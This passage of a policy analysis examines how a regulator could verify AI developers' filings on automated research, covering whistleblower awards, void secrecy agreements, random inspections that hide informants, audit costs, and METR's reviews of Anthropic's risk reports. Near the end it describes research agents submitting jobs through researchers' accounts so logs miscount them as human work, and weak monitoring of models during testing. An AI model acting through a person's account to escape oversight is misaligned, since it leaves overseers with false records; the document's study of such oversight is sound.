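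LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee in May 2025, and only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. Twenty-two groups sent the committee's chairman a letter of support, which Senator Grassley's office publicised in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The nearly identical amendment to the defence bill also covers contractors, which matters for automation filings because a contractor may run the cluster or label the research jobs.

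Sayidali and colleagues praise all three texts but have more reservations about the draft Great American AI Act than about the other two. They say all three would void secrecy agreements used against a whistleblower and bar advance agreements to arbitrate. All three also leave out unpaid outsiders who test models. A developer can revoke these testers' access at any time.

### Secrecy agreements that no court would enforce

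Voiding a secrecy agreement helps an engineer whom the developer has already sued more than one who is still deciding whether to report. An undecided engineer may not know that the agreement is void, and asking the company's lawyers would reveal that they are considering a report. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a report published in March by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, found that sweeping secrecy agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable.

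Even an engineer who is fairly sure of winning has to consider the cost of being sued. Suppose the developer has a 50 percent chance of suing, the defense would cost $300,000, and the engineer sees a 10 percent chance of having to pay $5 million in damages if the case goes to court. The agreement then adds $400,000 to the expected loss from reporting. It costs the developer almost nothing to include and may never have to be tested in court.

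SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The agreement can itself violate the rule. In the first case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened to discipline staff who discussed internal investigations without permission, even though the SEC had found no employee whom the form had silenced. In fiscal 2024 the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule, one of which led to an $18 million penalty.

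The rule also protects awards. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made employees give up any whistleblower award. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had contained a similar waiver and required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures. With such waivers, a developer could cancel a reward programme for every employee who signed one.

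Rule 21F-17 covers only communications with the SEC about securities law, so it would not help an engineer who told an AI regulator that their employer had reported a false compute share. The pending AI bills contain no similar rule. A filing law should copy the rule, set a penalty for each agreement that breaks it, and require developers to remind staff every year that they may talk to the regulator without asking anyone's permission.

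### When an inspection exposes the informant

A developer may not need to search phones if the regulator's own behaviour shows that somebody talked. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analyse this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, an authority wants to learn of wrongdoing from someone who has seen it, while the wrongdoer threatens to punish that person. Applied to a false filing, it works like this:

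1. The regulator decides how often it will inspect after a tip and how often without one.
2. The developer lets the people who know the truth understand that they will suffer if an inspection happens.
3. Each of them decides whether to report.
4. The developer sees whether the regulator inspects, but not whether anyone talked, and carries out its threat if there is an inspection.

Suppose a developer threatens to punish employees if the regulator inspects. If the regulator inspects only after a tip, employees who stay silent are safe, and the developer never has to carry out the threat as long as everyone stays silent. If the regulator sometimes inspects without a tip, silence no longer guarantees safety. After such an inspection, the developer must either punish employees who stayed silent as it wanted or fail to carry out its threat.

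A little algebra shows how much this helps. Let t be the chance of an inspection after a tip, r the chance without one, H the harm the developer threatens, and W the value of the award once an inspection begins, allowing for the odds of collecting it and the delay. An insider who cares only about money and expects colleagues to stay silent gains t(W − H) on average by reporting and loses rH by keeping quiet. Reporting is better when

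W > H(1 − r/t).

The regulator can therefore lower the award it needs to offer by inspecting more often without tips or by responding to tips less often. The chances of an inspection with and without a tip affect the award only through their ratio. Random inspections are expensive, so a regulator that can afford few of them may have to not act on some tips to keep its inspections from exposing whistleblowers.

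Suppose five people know that a filing is false, each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, and the developer threatens each with a loss of $10 million.

| Inspection without a tip (r) | Inspection after a tip (t) | If an inspection happens, chance that someone talked | Chance that a particular one of the five talked | Award needed (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 21% | $10 million |
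| 10% | 100% | 52% | 11% | $9 million |
| 10% | 50% | 35% | 7% | $8 million |
| 25% | 50% | 18% | 4% | $5 million |

If the regulator inspects only after tips, the developer can be certain after an inspection that one of the five engineers who knew the secret talked. If the regulator also inspects a random 10 percent of filings, it is almost as likely that nobody talked as that someone did. The developer could still punish all five after every inspection, but with quarterly filings, it would have a 34 percent chance of doing so in any given year even if they all stayed silent. Few companies would want to drive out five engineers who had kept the company's secret, especially when rivals would hire them.

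If the regulator holds back and acts on only half of its tips, each tip is half as likely to lead to a sanction, which weakens deterrence unless more people come forward. Postponing an inspection is usually better than cancelling it, because a developer that lies about its compute share will probably repeat the lie next quarter, and if it has to keep its logs, the evidence will still be there. The regulator could start each inspection on a random date within six months of the tip, except where the danger is urgent. The chip bill's 60-day deadline would make it far too easy to link an inspection to a recent tip.

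The records that examiners request can also expose the person who reported. If examiners arrive and ask for the scheduler log from the second week of June, the developer will know that a tip mentioned it and can check who opened it. Every inspection should therefore begin with the same list of records, whether or not there was a tip. This gives up some of the savings of a for-cause examination.

Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath later tested a related idea at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023). Workers answered a telephone survey about harassment by managers. In one version, the system recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so no manager could be sure that a particular worker had complained. The share of workers reporting physical harassment almost quadrupled from the 1.5 percent who reported it under direct questioning.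 An engineer's position is different because a regulator can't impose a sanction based on a randomly generated complaint. But the experiment suggests that deniability makes people more willing to report even when nobody pays them.

Random inspection doesn't protect an employee who reports if the developer has a better way to identify them than the regulator's visit. A copied file, a phone or a badge record can reveal who they are, however the regulator chooses its inspection dates.

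### Moving evidence without spilling secrets

Developers have reason to worry about employees taking confidential information. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI had found it on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television, according to a Reuters story in Dunya News, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device* (2026). The company said it had evidence that Alfozan planned to plant more devices, but no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data. No court has yet decided the case. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers the day after it found the device, but no public evidence connects them to it.

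A carelessly designed reward programme could make spying easier. Someone caught copying files could claim to be preparing a tip, and a foreign agent could pose as a whistleblower's lawyer. The regulator would also become a target, because one break-in might reveal the computing capacity and research plans of every large developer.

In the same case, OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify who had planted the device. A developer could use similar tools to find a whistleblower by searching millions of access records for the person who looked at a certain log shortly before an inspection.

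Reporting puts both the insider and the developer's secrets at less risk if the insider takes as little as possible out of the company. For most automation filings, a tip needs only four facts: which line is false, roughly what the true figure is, what the record is called and where the developer keeps it. An engineer can write this from memory, without opening a file they would not normally use that day. The regulator can then demand the record.

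Some insiders will fear that the developer will alter the log before the regulator sees it. The law could let them record the log's cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. The hash reveals almost nothing about the contents. If the log the developer later produces gives a different code, the regulator will know that it has changed, but not what the original contained. If an insider has good reason to expect the developer to destroy a record, the law should also allow them to copy the few lines needed to prove their claim. It should never protect anyone who copies model weights, source code or customer data, or who opens files they had no right to read.

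The insider also needs somebody safe to tell. A lawyer could submit the tip without naming the client, as the SEC allows. But a lawyer who usually handles accounting fraud may be poorly equipped to protect information that foreign intelligence services want. The regulator could publish a list of lawyers who have passed a security check, and pay for a first consultation so that people without savings can get advice.

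A small unit inside the regulator, staffed by people with security clearances, should receive tips through a system that has no connection to the agency's ordinary network. The examiners who visit the developer should know which records to collect, but not who sent the tip or whether there was one. Officials who handle tips should have to wait perhaps two years before working for a developer. Developers would have more reason to accept the scheme if an official who leaked a tip could be prosecuted as well as fired.

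The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects part of this route. It gives people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access to a file, and it doesn't clearly prevent a developer from suing for breach of contract. A filing law should bar such contract suits over tips that go to the cleared unit.

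None of this covers conversations with journalists or outside evaluators, and a reward programme probably should not cover them either. Journalists and evaluators cannot impose sanctions, and a developer has less assurance that they will protect its secrets. But developers do ask evaluators such as METR to examine their systems, and the dispute at OpenAI is partly about what staff could tell evaluators. Each developer could list what its contact person may share with an evaluator and give both of them a copy. If the developer later dismissed that person for sharing too much, a court could compare the person's messages with the list.

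### Reporting inside the company first

Developers would prefer staff to report a false figure to the company before going to the regulator. An internal report keeps the secret inside the company and lets it correct honest mistakes within days. Internal reporting may also help the company more than executives expect. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied employee reports to internal hotlines at about a thousand listed US companies. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. Many complaints can therefore be a sign that staff trust the system.

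The study doesn't prove that hotlines prevent wrongdoing, because well-run companies may both attract reports and stay out of trouble. It also doesn't measure whether outside awards draw people away from hotlines, as companies fear.

SEC data are somewhat reassuring on that point. More than three-quarters of the insiders who won awards in fiscal 2021 had first raised their concerns inside the company or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. So most of them went to the SEC after the company had a chance to act, even though an award was available from the start. The SEC encourages this by giving credit for internal reports. But the figure covers only people who won awards, and those who skipped the internal report may have won less often. The prospect of an award may also have changed how long insiders gave the company to respond.

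The law can unintentionally discourage employees from reporting internally first. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation applies only to people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager has to rely on other laws, so a cautious lawyer will advise going to the SEC first. A law on automation filings should protect both internal and external reports from the first day.

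SB 53 already requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk and to send monthly updates to the person who reported. Developers could use the same channel for disputed automation figures, as long as the reports go to someone who did not help prepare the filing. A committee of independent directors would be better placed to review them than the policy team that prepared the figures.

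Internal warnings are of little use if the people who receive them have other priorities. Casar and the other House Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin adds that the lawmakers found no mention of these warnings in OpenAI's August reply to their earlier questions.

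Insiders should therefore be free to choose whether to report internally. An insider who suspects an honest mistake loses little by telling the company first, as long as their claim to an award dates from that report. One who has seen an executive change the figure should go straight to the regulator. If only five people know the truth, the executive will learn from even an anonymous internal report that one of them objects, before the regulator has secured any evidence.

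## Checking tips and deciding how many audits to keep

A tip is only an allegation. The insider may be right, may have misread a log or may hold a grudge. The regulator has to tell these cases apart without punishing honest developers or spending as much as it would to audit every filing.

### From tip to finding

Suppose an engineer tells the regulator that a developer reported an autonomous compute share of 38 percent when its scheduler log shows 61 percent. A screener can test much of this without contacting the developer, by checking whether the filing contains the 38 percent figure, whether the gap is too wide to be an honest error, and whether someone in the engineer's job should have been able to see the log. The screener can also compare the figure with the rest of the filing. If the developer reported that its agents had gained wide new permissions while their share of compute stayed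 flat, the tip is more believable.

Many mistaken tips will come from honest people who measured something different from what the developer reported. Agents might start 61 percent of the jobs on a cluster but use only 38 percent of the chip-hours, because people launch the largest experiments. If the developer reported 38 percent, an engineer who watches the job queue could believe that the filing was false. One follow-up question would clear this up, so the regulator needs a way to write back to anonymous informants.

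The regulator must then make sure that the evidence survives. An order to preserve one particular log would point to the person who mentioned it. It would be safer to require every developer to keep its scheduler logs, approval records and draft filings for, say, three years, so that no special request is needed. Developers would also send the regulator a hash of each log every week, which would let examiners tell whether anyone had edited a log after its hash was sent.

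In the for-cause examination, the examiners collect the same records as in any other inspection and repeat the division. They should also check that the log is accurate. They could pick 100 chip-hours at random and trace each one to the job that used it and to the person or agent that started the job. This sample would estimate the true share to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to tell 61 percent from 38 percent. Estimating it to within five points would require a sample of about 400.

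If the law punishes only knowing falsehood, proving that a figure is wrong is not enough to establish a violation. Examiners also need drafts, messages and interviews to establish who knew it was wrong. They may conclude that the figure was right, that it was an honest mistake, or that the developer knew it was false, and only the last of these leads to a sanction and an award. Different officials should make the final decision after hearing the developer's answer, because examiners who have spent weeks looking for a lie may be reluctant to accept that the developer didn't tell one.

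A deadline helps the insider only if the regulator has the staff to meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework that requires federal evaluators to test each new model before release but lets the developer release it anyway if the evaluators run out of time. The strength of that requirement depends on the agency's capacity. If tips lapsed after 60 days, an understaffed regulator could similarly let them expire unexamined, so a tip should stay open until someone has examined it.

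### How many tips will be right

Suppose ten developers each file four times a year and 10 percent of the 40 filings are false. Suppose also that insiders report 45 percent of the false filings, the chance calculated earlier for 30 insiders, and mistakenly report 10 percent of the true ones. The regulator would then receive tips on an average of 1.8 of the four false filings and 3.6 of the 36 true ones, so only one tip in three would be right.

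The proportion depends heavily on how many filings are false to begin with:

| Filings that are false | Correct tips a year | Mistaken tips a year | Tips that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.4 | 2.8 | 66% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 33% |
| 2% | 0.4 | 3.9 | 8% |

A programme that deters most lies will therefore receive mostly mistaken tips. Officials who judged it by the accuracy of its tips might close it while it was working. Screeners who had rejected ten tips in a row might not read the eleventh carefully.

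Even if a filing that draws a tip has only a one in three chance of being false, the tip is a good reason to look, because a filing picked at random has only a one in ten chance. If all 30 insiders decide independently, a filing that draws at least two tips has a 73 percent chance of being false. But colleagues often talk, and two engineers may both make the same mistake, such as confusing jobs with chip-hours, so the screener should find out whether each of them saw the record separately.

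### Why unproven tips must not lead to sanctions

Beri and Baker, drawing on Givati's model, point out that a company has less reason to obey the law if it expects a fine whether or not it complies. The harm from false tips therefore depends on how often they succeed, not on how many people send them.

Punishing developers on tips alone would reduce the sanction needed to deter lying. If the regulator sanctioned every developer that a tip accused, the risk of a sanction would be 45 percent for a false filing and 10 percent for a true one, so lying would raise the risk by 35 percentage points. A sanction of about $570 million would then deter a lie worth $200 million. If the regulator had to prove tips first and could prove only half of the correct ones, the sanction would need to be $880 million.

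However, if an accusation were enough to earn an award, more people would accuse, and the share of true filings that drew tips would rise above 10 percent. At 30 percent, the sanction would have to be about $1.3 billion. At 45 percent, honest and dishonest developers would face the same risk, so no sanction, however large, would give them a reason to tell the truth.

Examining tips removes most of this danger. If examiners prove half of the correct tips and wrongly uphold 2 percent of the mistaken ones, the necessary sanction is about $890 million. It rises only to about $920 million even if 45 percent of true filings attract a mistaken tip. The regulator can therefore tolerate many mistaken tips as long as it almost never upholds one.

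The regulator can also be too strict. Beri and Baker point out that failing to punish a developer when a tip is true lowers the expected award and discourages the next whistleblower. When an examination ends without proof, the regulator could tell the insider what was missing, so that an engineer with access to better evidence can come back with it.

### Who should do the screening

Beri and Baker cite the criticism that the SEC's programme has only 30 to 50 staff to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office would receive far fewer serious tips, perhaps five or six a year from ten developers, but judging each one would take rare skills. The office might need six people: two engineers who have run large clusters, an accountant, two lawyers and someone to deal with informants.

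Recruiting them could be difficult. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in frontier models among the things an evaluator needs, along with independence, which includes holding no equity in the company it evaluates. Many people with the right experience own shares in a developer because developers pay staff partly in shares. The office would have to keep recruits away from their former employer's filings or make them sell their shares, which can be hard when the company is private.

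Good advice before employees submit tips would reduce the work of checking them. Beri and Baker suggest that the whistleblower office include an advice body to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. An adviser could explain the difference between jobs and chip-hours in ten minutes. If advice halved the number of mistaken tips in the example, the share of tips that are right would rise from a third to half.

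### ARI's scheduled reviews

ARI's blueprint makes scheduled review the main check on developers, but incident reports and whistleblower tips can prompt a for-cause examination between reviews. Federal evaluators would test the models. A standing team, based on the one the Federal Reserve keeps for the largest banks, would examine how each developer manages safety.

ARI wants both tests and examiners because they find different failures. A test can show that a model crossed a dangerous threshold and that the developer did nothing about it, while an examiner can find that the developer never ran the test.

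Private verifiers might later share the work of examining developers. At first the government would conduct every examination. Then, for each type of risk, the developer would also choose an accredited verifier. In the final phase two verifiers would examine each developer, one the developer chose and one the government assigned. Developers would pay the fees into a fund that the regulator controls, and a cap would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. The government would still do a share of the examinations and would always keep the capacity to conduct for-cause examinations.

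Most of these reviews check whether the developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI says the regulator may examine the developer's records if a quarterly filing warrants it, but a skilfully falsified filing looks like an ordinary one. A reward programme would give the regulator one reason to check the records behind such a filing, and random audits would give it a chance of finding the lie when nobody has reported it.

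### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing so far to an audit of an automation filing. Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily, and METR had no legal power to demand records.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic stated that none of them believed the model met the company's threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that statement. Five of the employees had at first given answers suggesting the model might meet the threshold. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds.

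METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It judged the statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. Also, the lowest available answer was "less than 50 percent", so even 16 reassuring answers could not have shown that the chance was very small. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

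That review took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. It did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had introduced by the time METR finished. METR also saw only summaries of the company's follow-up conversations, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

A later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had even less information because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal August report. The reviewers called it relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested, but they could not check the internal report against the records behind it.

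For METR's third and much more detailed piece of work, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

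They would not have been surprised by a speed-up near 1.3 or 3, and different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that the company's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. If a developer had reported a speed-up of 1.5, this audit could not have shown that the figure was wrong, let alone that anyone had lied. More auditors would not solve that problem. The compute share in the earlier example is much easier to audit because the rules define it and auditors can confirm it from a log.

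METR's access was also incomplete. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Confidential filings to a regulator would not need such redactions, although the public would still have to trust the regulator's conclusions.

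The August report is a good test of what reviewers add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

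No insider could have won an award for exposing the public statement, because it agreed with the company's central estimate. An outside reviewer could still point out how close that estimate was to two. But when a company hides a dataset, reviewers may not know to ask for it, while an employee may know it exists.

### What audits and an award office would cost

ARI doesn't estimate the cost of its standing team, and no regulator has yet audited an automation filing. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic give a rough idea of the labour. Two and a half people for 11 weeks is a little over half a year's work for one person. If an expert costs a regulator $500,000 a year with overheads, an audit of that size costs about $275,000, and auditing all 40 filings would cost $11 million a year. A standing team of five at each of the ten developers would cost $25 million a year.

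These sums could be wrong by a large factor. METR was trying to answer a broader question than whether one percentage was correct, so an audit of a well-defined figure might take much less time. But a government examiner would have to collect evidence that could survive a court challenge. The developer would also have costs, since its engineers would spend time finding records and answering questions.

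An award office with a staff of six would cost $3 million a year at the same rate, including the examinations that follow tips. The awards would come out of sanctions. Most of the office's cost, unlike an audit budget, is fixed because the office needs its staff even in a year when nobody reports.

None of these amounts is large compared with the $84 million a year that IFP wants for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or with a sanction of $880 million. A shortage of qualified examiners is therefore a stronger argument for rewards than saving money. Forty audits a year would occupy 22 experts full-time, and developers would compete to hire the same people.

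### Combining tips with random audits

Suppose a random audit detects 80 percent of the false filings it examines. With 30 insiders, the chance of a tip about a false filing is 45 percent. If the regulator also audits 10 percent of filings, or four a year, the chance that it detects the lie by one route or the other is

1 − (1 − 0.45)(1 − 0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 50 percent.

The audits add only about five percentage points. But with five insiders, the chance of a tip is about 10 percent, and the regulator would have to audit about 56 percent of filings to reach the same 50 percent. The table shows how many audits are needed in other cases, assuming $275,000 per audit and $3 million for the award office.

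| Insiders who know | Chance of a tip | Audits a year for 50% detection | Cost of audits and award office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 4 | $4.1 million |
| 30, with a shared mood that silences everyone in 80% of cases | 19% | 19 | $8.2 million |
| 20 | 33% | 13 | $6.6 million |
| 10 | 18% | 19 | $8.2 million |
| 5 | 10% | 22 | $9.1 million |
| No award office and no tips | 0% | 25 | $6.9 million |

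On these assumptions, rewards save money only if about 18 or more insiders know the truth and decide independently whether to report it. With five insiders, the office costs $3 million and replaces three audits that cost about $800,000 in total. If an audit cost five times as much, five insiders would be enough to justify the office. The comparison overstates the office's benefit by assuming that nobody would report without an award.

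But insiders can do more than help detect false reports. An auditor may establish that a figure was wrong but miss the email that proves somebody knew, because the auditor had no reason to ask for it.

Besides helping to hide informants, random audits can test whether insiders are reporting at all. If an audit finds a lie that 30 people knew about and none reported, the regulator should treat a lack of tips as weaker evidence that filings are true. But it will learn this slowly. If 10 percent of filings were false, four audits a year would find no lies in 72 percent of years and only about three in a decade.

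The regulator should concentrate its audits on filings that few insiders can check, because a developer can choose how many people see a figure and would hide a lie where few do. Suppose that 30 insiders know the facts behind each of 20 filings, and only five know those behind each of another 20. If the regulator spread 13 audits evenly, it would detect 60 percent of lies in the first group and 33 percent in the second. If it assigned two audits to the first group and 11 to the second, it would detect about half of the lies in each, and a developer would gain nothing by telling fewer people. The regulator would need an accurate count of the people with access to each figure, which it could get from access records.

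### What no insider will report

Some false figures have no witnesses because everyone at the company believes them. Suppose agents submit jobs through researchers' accounts, and the software that classifies jobs counts all of these as human work. The dashboard puts the agents' share at 38 percent when it is really 61 percent. All 30 engineers see the dashboard and believe it, so an award of any size would bring no tips. The regulator would also draw the wrong conclusion from the silence, since it assumes in its calculation that insiders know the truth. An auditor who traced 100 random chip-hours to their source would probably find the mistake.

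Employees may also misjudge how much AI helps them. Based on its experience running randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' work, METR doubts that staff can estimate this effect accurately in a survey. It is especially sceptical when staff who have spent little time with a model estimate what it could do at its best. A whole research team could therefore overstate or understate its productivity in good faith. Controlled experiments could correct such an error in a way that a tip could not.

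Other facts are missing because nobody measured them. If a developer never recorded how long people spent reviewing an agent's work, its engineers have no figure to compare with the filing. If the law required developers to measure this, engineers could report the breach, but they still could not supply the number. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. This problem affects audits as much as tips. It matters less for compute shares and headcounts than for the conclusions policymakers want to draw from them, such as whether people still control the research.

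### When fewer people know the facts

The calculation favours rewards most today, while developers still employ large research teams. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies named for several models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently, and most of these people would not have known any particular compute figure. Still, the lists suggest how many potential whistleblowers a dishonest executive might have had to worry about.

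If agents take over more of the work, the number of potential witnesses could fall from 30 to five without anyone trying to hide anything, just when a reliable filing is needed most. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain even if AI can do all the engineering, including company leaders, staff who build and maintain data centres, and people who oversee the AI systems. Reports of a false compute share would have to come mainly from the overseers, because the leaders may have ordered the lie and a data-centre technician knows how much power the chips draw but not who started the jobs. A rule that requires human oversight would therefore also preserve witnesses.

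Logs could replace part of what the missing engineers knew. The scheduler would record which person or agent started each job. A person who approved a job would sign the approval with a physical security key, so that an agent could not approve it through the person's account. Power meters or the cloud provider's bills would give an independent measure of the chips' total activity, which would make it harder to leave a whole cluster out of the filing.

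Weekly hashes would protect these records from later changes but would not show that the entries were true when made. A manager who signed 500 approvals in an hour would leave records that appear to show full human control, so the regulator would still need the review times and should sometimes ask the manager to explain a randomly chosen decision. No log would record a conversation in which two executives agreed to choose the most convenient definition.

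Reading millions of log entries would require AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. A regulator looking for deliberate lies should not depend on a model supplied by the developer it is examining. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers and have people check a sample of the results.

Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of "AI whistleblowers". A law could require developers to train their research agents to report violations and refuse to help with them. A dishonest developer might remove this behaviour, but whoever did so could report it. The idea is untested, and an agent that misunderstood a filing could send thousands of mistaken tips. Because it involves no money, it would replace an award programme rather than extend one.

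### Insiders among six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues studied how rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, which is a harder problem than a domestic regulator faces. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

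The layers that depend on people are the most readily available, because whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new hardware and governments have long experience of both. The technical layers still require substantial research, and until it is done, a determined state could probably get around them. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A government might confine a violation to a small group of people it had vetted and watched.

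Insiders can also protect the technical checks. Falsifying a power meter's readings would require technicians, each of whom could report the tampering, so a shrinking research team does less harm. For automation filings, chips and sensors could help establish which programs ran and how much computing they used, but probably not whether a person had made a real decision to run them.

Interviews could be the most useful addition to an award programme. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected party regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had talked. Inside, employees could compare the official declarations with what they knew from their own work. A regulator could likewise show cluster engineers the compute share their company had reported each quarter and ask whether it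 was right.

An engineer who would never volunteer a tip might still be unwilling to lie when asked directly. If interviews raised each of five insiders' chance of disclosing the truth from 2 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one would disclose it would rise from 10 to 41 percent. The regulator would then need about eight random audits a year, instead of 22, to reach 50 percent detection. Nobody has measured the effect of such interviews at an AI company, and loyal staff may lie. A regulator could measure it at little extra cost by interviewing the staff behind a few filings it had already chosen to audit and comparing their answers with the logs.
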